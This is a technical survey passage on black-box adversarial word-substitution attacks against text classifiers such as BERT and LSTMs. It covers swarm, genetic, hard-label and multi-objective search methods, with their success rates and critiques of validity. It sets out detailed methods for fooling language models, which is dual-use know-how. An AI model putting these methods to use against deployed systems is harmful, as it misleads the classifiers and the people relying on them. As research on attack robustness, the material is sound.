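A particle on the number line can overshoot the best values found so far, but a word in a sentence either stays the same or is replaced by the corresponding word in one of the best sentences. Only mutation can therefore introduce a word that neither the particle nor the best sentences contain. In practice, the method is close to a genetic algorithm that stores the best sentences from earlier iterations but has no selection step.

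The substitutes for each word are fixed from the start, as in the attack by Jia and colleagues, but a move can still change too many words. Zang and colleagues discard adversarial examples with more than 25% of their words changed.

### Mutation

Every particle starts as the original text with one random substitution. After each move, it mutates with probability

max(0, 1 − 2 × modification rate).

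A text with 10% of its words changed mutates 80% of the time, and one at the 25% cap still mutates half the time. The formula makes changes accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them at the cap. The paper prints "min" instead of "max" in the formula, and as printed, no particle would ever mutate.

The paper describes mutation only as a random substitution, but TextAttack's version queries the model on every substitute for every word. It finds the best substitute at each position, then picks which position to change with probability proportional to the improvement. For a sentence with ten replaceable words and 11 substitutes each, one mutation takes 110 queries, compared with at most four for Perturb in the 2018 attack. If all 60 particles mutate, one round takes 6,600 queries.

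### Substitutes from sememes

A sememe is a minimal unit of meaning. The HowNet database uses about 2,000 sememes to describe each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

The attack changes only content words, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and each substitute must have the same part of speech as the original. It also corrects inflection. To replace "actors", it looks up "actor", finds a substitute such as "performer", and restores the plural to get "performers".

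HowNet supplies far more substitutes per word than the alternatives, as the averages in the table show. "Embeddings" means the 2018 combination of counter-fitted vectors and a language model, and "synonyms" means WordNet, an English thesaurus database. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging 17 words and labelled positive or negative.

| Word source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
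| Embeddings | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Synonyms | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Sememes | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.9 |

Allowing more substitutes per word makes the search space much larger. A sentence with five replaceable words has 4^5 = 1,024 versions, counting the original, if each word has three substitutes, and 12^5 = 248,832 if each has 11.

Zang and colleagues argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but their own example suggests that this isn't always true. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", they found no substitutes in WordNet but more than 60 in HowNet, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". These are foods, but they aren't synonyms of "pie". With only 2,000 sememes to describe so many words, words with the same sememes often share only a category. Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" rarely affects whether a film review is positive, but it could easily change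 the correct answer in SNLI.

The matching rule also doesn't check which sense of a word the sentence uses. In one published attack, "the only bright spots" in a film became "the only shimmering spots", which takes the figurative "bright" literally. Inflection can go wrong too. For example, "the best oliver stone flick" became "the bestest oliver stone flick". Other substitutions are good, such as changing "utter lack of tension" to "utter dearth of tension".

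### Testing the search and the word source separately

Zang and colleagues combined three word sources with three search methods, which makes it possible to change one while holding the other fixed. The genetic search is the one from 2018. The greedy search, which Ren and colleagues had published in 2019, uses estimates of each word's influence on the model to choose replacements. The victims were a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, and the test texts were ones that the models had classified correctly. The success rates, in percent, were:

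| Word source | Search | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Embeddings | Greedy | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| Synonyms | Genetic | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
| Synonyms | Greedy | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
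| Synonyms | Swarm | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| Sememes | Greedy | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| Sememes | Swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

Two combinations are missing here, embeddings with swarm search and sememes with genetic search. The paper reports identical success rates for them in all six columns but different modification rates, so at least one row probably contains a copying error.

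The full attack beat the 2018 attack by an average of 23 percentage points. The remaining rows show roughly where that gain came from. Replacing genetic search with swarm search added an average of 5.4 points when both used synonyms. Replacing synonyms with sememes in swarm search added 9.4 points, nearly all of it on the short texts, because success on IMDB was already close to 100%. On SST-2 and SNLI, a plain greedy search with sememes beat swarm search with synonyms in three of the four cases.

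With the same synonyms, swarm search succeeded on 61.8% of items against the LSTM on SNLI, compared with 51.4% for the genetic attack. At least some of the genetic attack's failures on short texts therefore occurred because its search missed texts that could fool the model.

This experiment doesn't show how efficient swarm search is. Zang and colleagues gave both methods 60 candidates and 20 rounds, and swarm search also did better when they varied these numbers, but they didn't report how many queries each method used. If their mutation step resembled TextAttack's, swarm search used many more queries per round, so the comparison was unequal.

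With victim models this old, the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Modification, grammar and human judgement

The new attack usually changed fewer words and introduced fewer grammatical errors. The error column shows how much the number of errors rose relative to the original text, according to the program LanguageTool. These are the results against BERT:

| Attack | Words changed: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | Increase in errors: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
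|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic | 7.4% | 10.4% | 13.0% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| Synonyms, greedy | 4.5% | 8.5% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 11.7% |
| Sememes, swarm | 3.7% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Most of the grammatical improvement came from the word source. Against BERT on IMDB, the three searches that used sememes raised grammatical errors by 1.6% to 1.8%, while those that used embeddings raised them by 4.2% to 8.0%. Swarm search raised errors the most of the three with embeddings, so it has no general advantage in grammar.

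For the human evaluation, three crowd workers labelled each of 200 adversarial SST-2 texts per attack, and the majority vote decided the label. They also rated whether each text seemed machine-generated (1), uncertain (2) or human-written (3).

| Text | Valid, LSTM | Valid, BERT | Naturalness, LSTM | Naturalness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic | 65.5% | 74.5% | 2.21 | 2.17 |
| Synonyms, greedy | 72.0% | 66.5% | 2.19 | 2.17 |
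| Sememes, swarm | 70.5% | 72.0% | 2.21 | 2.18 |

On the unaltered sentences, the workers agreed with the correct label 90% of the time and gave an average naturalness rating of 2.30. The three attacks did not differ significantly in validity, but all three were significantly worse than the originals. The workers gave a different label to almost three in ten of the new attack's "successes". If the sample was representative, the new attack's 91.2% success rate on BERT falls to about 66% when only valid successes are counted, compared with 49% for the 2018 attack.

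Zang and colleagues also tested the 2018 attack with looser limits, allowing 20 neighbours instead of eight, doubling the distance limit to 1 and keeping ten words after the language model filter instead of four. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the figures gives 49% valid successes before and 47% after, so the looser settings added only invalid examples. Sememes also enlarged the search space, but without a comparable loss of validity, which makes a good case for using them.

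Retraining on the attack's output helped only a little. Zang and colleagues added 692 adversarial examples to the SST-2 training data, an increase of 10%, and the attack's success rate against the LSTM fell from 93.8% to 90.9%. When they used 692 examples checked by hand for validity, the rate fell to 89.5%. The difference is probably because invalid examples train the model on wrong labels.

### Later swarm attacks

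*LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) changed three parts of the search. It drew the starting velocities from a Lévy flight, a random process with mostly short steps and occasional very long ones. It gave each particle an inertia that depended on its fitness. It also made mutation greedy, always choosing the best single replacement. LEAP succeeded on 79.1% of texts on average across three datasets and three models, compared with 73.0% for the earlier swarm attack.

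LEAP takes its substitutes from WordNet. Xiao and colleagues justify this partly by saying that HowNet's search space is too small, but Zang and colleagues counted three to four times as many substitutes from HowNet as from WordNet.

TextAttack's developers added LEAP to the library and, in August 2026, compared it with the plain swarm search, using the same WordNet substitutes and constraints for both. The victim was a convolutional network trained on AG News. TextAttack's documentation gives these results:

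| | No query limit, 20 texts | Limit of 2,000 queries, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, success rate | 95% | 24% |
| Plain swarm, success rate | 95% | 23% |
| LEAP, average queries | 44,072 | 1,541 |
| Plain swarm, average queries | 46,753 | 1,560 |

LEAP ran in less than half the time when there was no query limit, but it hardly improved the search otherwise, and under the limit the two versions differed by only one text. The more striking result is that both versions needed over 40,000 queries per text to reach 95% success, and with 2,000 they failed on about three texts in four.

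The Lévy flight probably has no effect in TextAttack's implementation, which gives every word in a particle the same starting velocity. The code then replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between the words' velocities. If the update follows the formula above, the starting value adds the same amount to every word's velocity and cancels out. The softmax also makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a move copies about one word on average, whereas a sigmoid at velocity 0 would copy half of them.

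Huang and Chen's attack on Chinese text changes the search space more than the search method. It replaces a word with an expression that readers can connect to it through a chain of associations. For example, the Chinese word for "naive" leads to the English word "naive", which leads to three Chinese characters that sound like it but literally mean "take clothes". Other links use pinyin (Chinese written in Latin letters), abbreviations, similar-looking characters and characters split into their parts. The attack considers only the most influential third of the words.

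A particle either copies a word from the swarm's best sentence or steps to a random neighbour in the graph of associations. Repeated steps could take a word far from the original, so the fitness function penalises long chains:

fitness = (1 − confidence in the correct label) / total number of steps from the original words

This addresses the drift that affected the 2018 attack, but it can also rank candidates badly. Suppose a model has two labels. A text one step from the original that leaves 60% confidence in the correct label has a fitness of 0.40, although it doesn't fool the model. A text three steps away that cuts confidence to 20% fools the model but has a fitness of only 0.27. The published algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns the text with the highest fitness, so it could return the first text instead of the second. It would avoid this if it first checked which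 candidates fool the model, then used chain length only to choose among them.

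## Attacks without confidence scores and with several goals

In most of the text attacks described so far, fitness measures how close a candidate comes to fooling the victim model, while constraints protect the quality of the text. This doesn't work under hard-label access, where all candidates that haven't yet fooled the model look the same to the attacker. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) swaps the two roles. Its attack first finds some altered text that fools the model, however clumsy, and then evolves it towards the original. Fitness is similarity to the original, which the attacker can compute without the model, and every candidate must fool the model. The Boundary Attack on images had already worked this way, starting from noise that the model misclassified and moving towards the original image.

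### The three stages

1. Initialisation. The attack picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them one by one with random substitutes until the label changes. If it runs out of words first, it has failed. The substitutes are a word's 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, minus those with a different part of speech.
2. Restoration. The attack tries putting back each original word by itself. It notes which of these restorations leave the model fooled and how similar each resulting text is to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. It then makes the restorations cumulatively, starting with the one that gives the highest similarity, and stops as soon as the next one would undo the attack.
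3. Genetic search. Mutation picks a word that is still replaced and tries the original word first. If the original word would undo the attack, mutation tries every substitute and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while still fooling the model. The first population holds one such mutant for each replaced word. In every generation, the attack crosses two parents by uniform crossover, discards children that no longer fool the model, and mutates the others at a random position. The best candidate survives unchanged.

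Take the review "The film is a slow and tired comedy with weak jokes and a silly ending". It has 15 words, so the attack may replace four. With invented labels, the search might go like this:

| Text | Word 5 | Word 7 | Word 11 | Word 14 | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | tired | jokes | silly | negative |
| After initialisation | leisurely | fatigued | gags | goofy | positive |
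| After restoration | leisurely | tired | gags | goofy | positive |
| Mutant A | plodding | tired | gags | goofy | positive |
| Mutant B | leisurely | tired | quips | goofy | positive |
| Mutant C | leisurely | tired | gags | silly | positive |
| Child of A and C | plodding | tired | gags | silly | positive |
| Child of B and C | leisurely | tired | quips | silly | negative |

The restoration stage first puts back "tired". Putting back "jokes" as well would return the label to negative, so the stage ends without trying "silly" in the new text. Mutation then restores "silly", and the attack still succeeds. The child of A and C combines that restoration with a closer synonym for "slow", which leaves two changed words instead of four. The child of B and C also combines two improvements, but together they make the attack fail, so the search discards it.

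Crossover can't guarantee that a child still fools the model, and checking costs a query for every new child.

All the children in a generation come from the same pair of parents, which limits the search. Any two members of the first population differ at no more than two positions, so their 29 children can include only one new text, and the rest are copies of a parent or of the text before mutation. Weak selection also limits the search. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(similarity), so a candidate with similarity 0.90 is only 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.80.

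### How much the genetic step adds

The hard-label attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.0% to 1.1% while changing 3.13% of the words. TextFooler, a greedy attack that uses confidence scores, left accuracy at 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. On SNLI, the hard-label attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.1% to 5.2%, with 16.7% of the words changed.

The attack did better on IMDB despite having less information, and one likely reason is that it had no query limit. Replacing 6% of the words in a 215-word review means changing about 13 positions. The attack may mutate each position up to 25 times, with up to 51 queries per mutation, which allows about 16,600 queries for mutation alone.

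Maheshwary and colleagues measured the contribution of each stage against BERT:

| Stages after initialisation | IMDB, words changed | IMDB, similarity | SNLI, words changed | SNLI, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| Restoration only | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| Genetic search only | 4.2% | 0.81 | 18.0% | 0.37 |
| Both | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

On IMDB, simple restoration achieves most of the reduction, and the genetic search then roughly halves what is left. Without the restoration stage, the genetic search was at least five times slower. The third row doesn't show how a genetic algorithm performs without restoration, though, because every mutation first tries the original word. There is also no row for mutation without crossover, so we can't tell whether crossover helped.

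The group also asked people to judge a random quarter of the adversarial examples from each dataset. The judges gave 96% of the IMDB texts and 92% of the SNLI texts their original label. They rated grammar at 4.44 out of 5 for IMDB and 4.13 for SNLI, and similarity of meaning at 0.93 out of 1 for IMDB and 0.90 for SNLI. The grammar ratings are hard to interpret without ratings for the unaltered texts.

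At least one of the published SNLI examples is invalid. The premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis. The model's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral", which is correct for the new hypothesis.

### Later hard-label attacks

Most later hard-label attacks still started from a bad adversarial example but replaced the genetic search, mainly because a population uses so many queries. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues) keeps a single candidate, represented by the differences between its word vectors and those of the original text. The attack adds random noise to these differences, rounds each word to the nearest member of its substitution set, and checks whether the new text is more similar to the original. It uses the result to estimate which way to move. Noise works better here than in a direct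 copy of the image attack because rounding can't produce a word from outside the set. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also uses estimated gradients.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *HQA-Attack* that inaccurate gradient estimates also waste queries, and they improve the restoration stage instead. Their attack re-ranks the possible restorations after each one and stops only when no single original word can be restored without the attack failing, so in the example above it would have restored "silly" before searching further. For each word that remains changed, it then tests five random substitutes, uses word vectors to estimate which direction increases similarity, and picks a substitute in that direction that still fools the model.

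Their ablation again shows how much restoration matters. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, random initialisation changed 31.0% of the words, and the full attack reduced this to 3.3%. Removing the directed search raised the figure to 3.9%, while removing restoration raised it to 17.2%.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps a population of only four candidates and learns which words matter. If a text still fools the model after the attack changes a word, that position evidently matters little, so the attack lowers its weight. It raises the weight if the change makes the text stop fooling the model. The attack is then more likely to alter or restore words at positions with low weights.

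Yu and colleagues also swapped parts of the older genetic attack back in, which comes closer to isolating crossover than the 2020 ablation did. With 2,000 queries against BERT on IMDB, the results were:

| Version | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| TextHacker | 81.5% | 3.4% |
| With the older crossover | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| With the older mutation | 79.1% | 6.1% |

How the attack mixes parents made little difference here, while knowing which words to change nearly halved the number of changes.

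In the same tests, the original hard-label genetic attack succeeded on 77.0% of IMDB reviews, compared with 50.9% for the 2018 genetic attack and 60.3% for the swarm attack, even though both of those use confidence scores. The difference probably comes from how the attacks start. Any adversarial text with less than 25% of its words changed counted as a success, and on a long review a hard-label attack can often meet that limit by replacing words at random and then restoring some of them. The score-based attacks need many small steps to reach a first success. On the short SNLI hypotheses, with 500 queries, the hard-label genetic attack did worst, succeeding on 57.2%, compared with 67.2% for the 2018 attack and 70.7% for the swarm attack.

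*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) returned to starting from the original text. The attack makes as many copies of the text as the text has words, masks random words in each copy, records each copy's label, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present. The model's coefficients estimate each word's importance. Yu and colleagues had doubted that labels could provide much information at this stage, because most changes to an original text leave the label the same. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report higher success rates than earlier hard-label attacks under small query budgets, so masking several words at once apparently provides some useful information.

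*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these attacks, which uses sampling. At each step, the attack picks a random position from those changed during initialisation and proposes a random substitute there. It scores the proposal for text quality and for how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label. It usually rejects a poor proposal without querying the model, but sometimes accepts one so that it can escape local optima, which are texts that no single change improves. Guo and colleagues criticise the genetic attack for getting stuck in such optima and for the number of queries it uses.

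Both Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues compared attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews and 1,000 queries. The shares of words changed were:

| Attack | Measured by Liu and colleagues | Measured by Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic (2020) | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| LeapAttack | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| HQA-Attack | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| LBA | – | 3.7% |

The results in the two columns differ widely. Guo and colleagues count the queries spent on initialisation, which may explain some of the difference. Each group also found its own attack best, and HQA-Attack fell from first place to fourth when its competitors tested it. The genetic attack came last in both columns, but its 3.13% without a query limit is lower than any figure in the table. It needs many queries, but with enough of them it finds texts at least as close to the original as the other attacks do.

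A tight query budget also makes the results less valid. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label altered versions of 50 IMDB reviews, each produced with at most 700 queries. The volunteers' labels were correct for 64.4% of the genetic attack's texts and 90.6% of LBA's. On the short MR texts, with 100 queries, the figures were 62.8% and 70.4%, so even LBA, the newest attack, changed or obscured the sentiment of many texts. Within 50 queries, LBA fooled a GPT-4o model on 71.7% of MR texts, but it changed almost 20% of the words, so some of those successes are probably invalid too.

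### Ranking by several goals at once

Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, changed fitness in a different way. Their attack has access to confidence scores, but it gives each candidate three fitness values instead of one:

- the absolute change in the victim model's score;
- the overlap with the original text, which is the number of matching words in matching positions divided by the size of the two texts' union;
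- the similarity of meaning, measured by the sentence encoder InferSent.

For two texts of ten words that differ in one, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. With two differences it is 8/12, or 0.67.

The attack ranks candidates on three objectives using Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

| Candidate | Change in score | Overlap | Similarity |
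|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

A dominates C because it changes the score more and is equal on the other two objectives. B also dominates C because it is better on all three. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A changes the score more and B is closer to the original.

NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for several objectives, pools parents and children and sorts them into groups. The top group contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A and B. The next contains those that only the top group dominates, and so on. The algorithm fills the new population from the top group down. If a group is too big for the remaining places, it selects the candidates farthest from their neighbours in fitness, to keep a range of compromises.

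#### Operators

The attack uses a population of 64 and runs for at most 60 generations. Mutation replaces a word with a close neighbour or passes the whole sentence through a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The network's most probable output is usually the same sentence, and its next four usually differ by one or two words. The attack picks one of the five at random. In a combined mode, half the population gets typing errors instead, such as two swapped letters or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key.

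Like the 2019 attack by Wang and colleagues, this attack uses a single random cut for crossover. It keeps a normal and a mutated form of every candidate and crosses the two forms separately, so two parents produce four children.

The first objective is flawed because it also rewards texts that make the model more confident in the correct label. It measures absolute change, so a rise from 60% confidence to 90% counts as much as a fall to 30%, though only the fall fools the model. The ranking also favors some texts that don't fool the model. For example, no altered text can dominate the original, because none has an overlap of 1.

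#### Results

The victim models were three LSTMs whose input was characters, words or both. The combined mode with the neural mutation succeeded on an average of 65.7% of SST-2 sentences and 36.5% of IMDB reviews. DeepWordBug, an attack based on typing errors, averaged 43.9% and 18.1%. Word replacement alone averaged about 50% and 27%, so typing errors contributed a good deal to the genetic attack's results. These IMDB rates are far below the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues reported in 2018, although the models and constraints differed.

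Thirty-four students and researchers in computer science compared original and altered texts, giving 831 responses. They assigned both texts the same label 94% of the time and judged the meaning to be the same 85% of the time. On average, they rated naturalness and grammar 3.2 out of 5 for altered texts and 3.5 for originals. The abstract says that users could not distinguish original from adversarial texts in 94% of cases, but it is much easier for two texts to get the same label than to be indistinguishable.

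### Searching over fewer and fewer words

*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced TAMPERS, a score-based attack whose main objective is to change as few words as possible. A greedy search first replaces the most influential words until the model is fooled. The attack then restores the least influential of these words and runs a genetic algorithm over the others to find a new combination that still fools the model. If it finds one, it restores another word and searches again. When a search fails, the attack stops and returns the last combination that worked.

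TAMPERS reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 94.7% to 0.3% and changed 2.3% of the words, compared with 8.7% for TextFooler. It took 98 seconds per review, while the 2018 genetic attack took 2,477 and the swarm attack 1,495. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that restarting the genetic search after every restoration requires many queries.

Changing fewer words doesn't necessarily preserve the meaning better. In one published example, TAMPERS made a single replacement, turning "a good film" into "a harmless film", which is much fainter praise. In another, "a masterful production" became "a tyrannical preparation". When an attack changes so few words, each change must have a large effect on the model, which favours substitutes that alter the meaning.

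### Three ways to protect grammar

An attack can treat grammar as one term in a weighted sum, as a hard constraint or as a separate objective in a Pareto ranking. Suppose four candidates all fool the model:

| Candidate | Similarity to original | New grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.95 | 2 |
| K | 0.92 | 1 |
| L | 0.90 | 0 |
| M | 0.85 | 1 |

A weighted sum might score each text as its similarity minus w for every error. J wins if w is below 0.025, and L wins if w is above it. No value of w makes K the winner, although no other candidate dominates it. The result therefore depends on the attacker's choice of w, and some reasonable compromises cannot win whatever w is.

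LBA uses a weighted sum of this kind, giving 25% of the weight to similarity, 50% to the reduction in changed words, 15% to grammar and 10% to fluency. Guo and colleagues chose these weights by testing several combinations on MR. Shifting weight towards fluency improved fluency but raised the share of changed words from 12.4% to 15.5%. The grammar term is weak because it only checks whether a proposal has more errors than the current text, so it does not penalise errors that are already there. The fluency term, as printed, has the wrong sign, because it grows as the text becomes less fluent and the formula adds it to the quality score.

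A hard constraint that allows no new errors leaves only L. This is the strictest protection against errors because no gain in similarity can make up for one. But if L weren't in the population, the search would have no candidates left. Crossover makes this more likely because it can introduce errors that neither parent had. The hard-label genetic attack has a hard constraint that candidates must fool the model, but for grammar it only requires a matching part of speech.

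A Pareto ranking keeps J, K and L and drops M. This gives the search more material to work with, but it protects J as firmly as L, so something else has to make the final choice. Mathai and colleagues left grammar out of their ranking altogether and considered it only at the end, when they chose among the successful candidates by

score = overlap × similarity / (language-model loss)^1.2.

A lower loss means a more fluent text. This step comes after the search, so it can only pick the most fluent of the surviving texts. Adding grammar as a fourth objective would have let it influence the search, but with more objectives, fewer candidates dominate one another and the ranking becomes less selective.

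None of these papers compares the three methods within the same search. A hard constraint seems best for errors that a program can detect reliably, such as "the snacks is overpriced" in one of TAMPERS's examples. It is less suitable for fluency, where any cut-off is arbitrary. All three methods depend on what the checker can detect. In one of LBA's published examples, "top notch" service became "top buttocks", which a checker that looks only at parts of speech would accept, since "notch" and "buttocks" are both nouns.

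## Choosing replacements from context: GAversary and language models

Most of the attacks described so far start with a word, look up substitutes for it, and use the surrounding words only to reject bad ones. An attack can instead start from the surrounding words and look for something that fits between them. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) tried this with ordinary word vectors in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. Language models can go further and write the whole altered sentence.

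### A list of changes

GAversary, the attack by Singh and colleagues, is score-based and runs inside TextAttack. It stores each candidate as a list of changes to the original text. If the original is "green grapes are very tasty", the list (2, apples), (4, highly) stands for "green apples are highly tasty", and an empty list stands for the original.

In crossover, each change has a 50% chance of reaching the child. If both parents have changed the same word, the child takes one of the two replacements at random.

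| | Word 2 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | apples | highly | – | green apples are highly tasty |
| Parent 2 | plums | – | delicious | green plums are very delicious |
| A possible child | plums | highly | – | green plums are highly tasty |

The lists save memory but give the same result as uniform crossover on full texts, so two changes that work separately can still clash when a child inherits both. GAversary has no check for this, as it imposes no constraint on part of speech, similarity or the number of changes.

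The attack builds its first population by mutating each empty list five times, so the search starts with up to five changed words per text. On a 20-word review, that can already exceed the 20% cap of the 2018 attack. Fitness depends only on how close the model is to the wrong label, so the search doesn't reward restoring an original word. Singh and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each replacement in future work.

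### Finding a word for the gap

To mutate a text, the attack picks a random word, skipping very common ones such as "the" and "to", hides it, and estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on each side. The possible replacements are the words whose counter-fitted GloVe vectors are nearest to that estimate, and the attack keeps the one that moves the victim model furthest toward the wrong label.

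Singh and colleagues give no formula for the gap's vector. GloVe has one fixed vector per word and none for an empty place, so the attack has to construct it somehow. The obvious way is to average the vectors of the surrounding words, but this finds words on the same topic, not words that fit the sentence. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, with these invented values:

| Word | Coordinates |
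|---|---|
| quick | (1, 2) |
| brown | (3, 0) |
| fox | (4, 1) |
| lazy | (3, 1) |
| dog | (4, 1) |
| Average of the five | (3, 1) |
| hound | (3.5, 0.5) |
| leapt | (1, 3) |

"Hound" is 0.7 from the average and "leapt" is 2.8, so the attack would produce "The quick brown fox hound over the lazy dog". An average also ignores word order, which largely determines whether a noun or a verb belongs in the gap.

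Even with a better estimate, hiding the original word would still remove the only direct evidence of what it meant. In "The acting was superb throughout", "excellent" and "dreadful" fit the gap equally well. Counter-fitting moves the vectors for those two words apart, but that doesn't help if the attack never compares a replacement with "superb". The attack would then keep "dreadful", because it lowers the positive score most, and produce a genuinely negative review instead of an adversarial example.

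The published examples contain few errors of either kind. GAversary changed "figures" to "numerals" in "figures from the real-life story", "tears" to "crying", "unclear" to "nebulous" and "to portray themselves" to "to describes themselves". These replacements look like neighbours of the original word, chosen with little regard for the sentence. "Numerals" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "figures", and "to" should be followed by "describe". GAversary also changed "the screen" to "per screen", although it should skip "the". Singh and colleagues saw the same mistake several times in the output of A2T, an attack that looks up neighbours of the original word in counter-fitted vectors. GAversary's program may therefore work more like the older lookup than its description suggests.

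BAE, another attack in their comparison, hides a word and has BERT predict replacements from the context.

| Original | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a powerful piece of filmmaking | short | emphatic | emphatic |
| sorrow | humor | bereavement | unchanged |
| tears | greed | sobs | crying |
| mr | love | mister | mister |

Choosing replacements from context usually produces grammatical text but does not reliably preserve meaning. "A short piece of filmmaking" is better English than "a emphatic piece", but it no longer praises the film. BAE made these changes even though it checks sentence similarity.

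### Results on MR and AG News

Singh and colleagues attacked three models on each dataset. These are the models' accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset and model | Before attack | After BAE | After A2T | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 76.8 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 5.8 |
| MR, LSTM | 77.9 | 25.0 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 36.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |
| AG News, WordCNN | 91.6 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 56.9 |
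| AG News, LSTM | 91.6 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.2 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most in every row. Its success rate against BERT was about 77% on MR but only 23% on AG News, where several words usually indicate the same news topic.

It also changed more words and used more queries. The ranges cover the three models:

| | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
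| MR, words changed | 12–14% | 11–14% | 20–21% |
| MR, queries | 57–63 | 14–18 | 89–133 |
| AG News, words changed | 7% | 8–9% | 12–13% |
| AG News, queries | 114–123 | 25–27 | 204–218 |

GAversary changed 1.5 to 2 times as many words as BAE and A2T did. Its average sentence similarity was 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the other two. Its extra queries didn't always make it slower. Against the WordCNN on MR, GAversary took 66 seconds and BAE took 666, probably because BAE has to run BERT to propose substitutes. With BERT as the victim model, GAversary and BAE took about equally long, and A2T took roughly a quarter of that time.

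#### How much of this is the genetic algorithm?

The query counts are hard to reconcile with the published method. The paper describes a population of 60 but lists 20 in its settings. Even with 20 candidates, the first population needs 100 mutations. Comparing just two substitutes for each mutation would take 200 queries, more than the average for a whole attack on MR. Either the counts leave out some queries, or most attacks stop before the first crossover.

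The number of changed words fits the second explanation. On MR, GAversary changed about four words in a 20-word text. If ten words are eligible, five random picks select 4.1 different words on average, so the first population would already contain about four changes per text. The results may come more from starting with several greedy replacements than from breeding better combinations of them.

The compared attacks also have different constraints. According to TextAttack's documentation, A2T limits the share of changed words, the distance between word vectors and the loss of sentence similarity, and requires matching parts of speech. BAE has only the sentence similarity check, and GAversary has none of these constraints. Because of such differences, the documentation advises against comparing complete attacks directly. Comparing A2T with black-box attacks is also unfair because it uses the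 model's gradients to decide which words to change first.

An earlier genetic attack would have been a more informative baseline. The library already contained the 2018 attack, its faster version and the 2019 attack with repeated replacement. The 2018 attack also queries the victim model about each substitute and uses a language model to judge context, so GAversary's main novelty is the vector for the gap. Running the same genetic search twice, once with gap-based substitutes and once with neighbours of the original word, would have measured how much the vector contributes. Singh and colleagues didn't run this test, and their results can't separate the effect of using context from that of having no constraints.

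They report no test with human readers. They acknowledge that all three attacks replaced names and abbreviations, for example by changing "Melbourne" to another Australian city. This change makes a sports report false without changing its topic, so the example is still valid for a topic classifier, but it wouldn't be for a system that checks facts.

### Letting a language model write the child

A word-by-word attack has to choose a replacement and then hope that the rest of the sentence still agrees with it. A language model can change the rest of the sentence too. Recall the parents "The employees seemed rude" and "The staff appears rude", whose child under uniform crossover could be "The employees appears rude". A language model given both parents could write:

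- as crossover, "The employees appear rude";
- as mutation of that child, "The employees come across as impolite".

The first sentence combines a change from each parent and corrects the verb. The second replaces two words with four, which an attack limited to one-for-one substitution cannot do.

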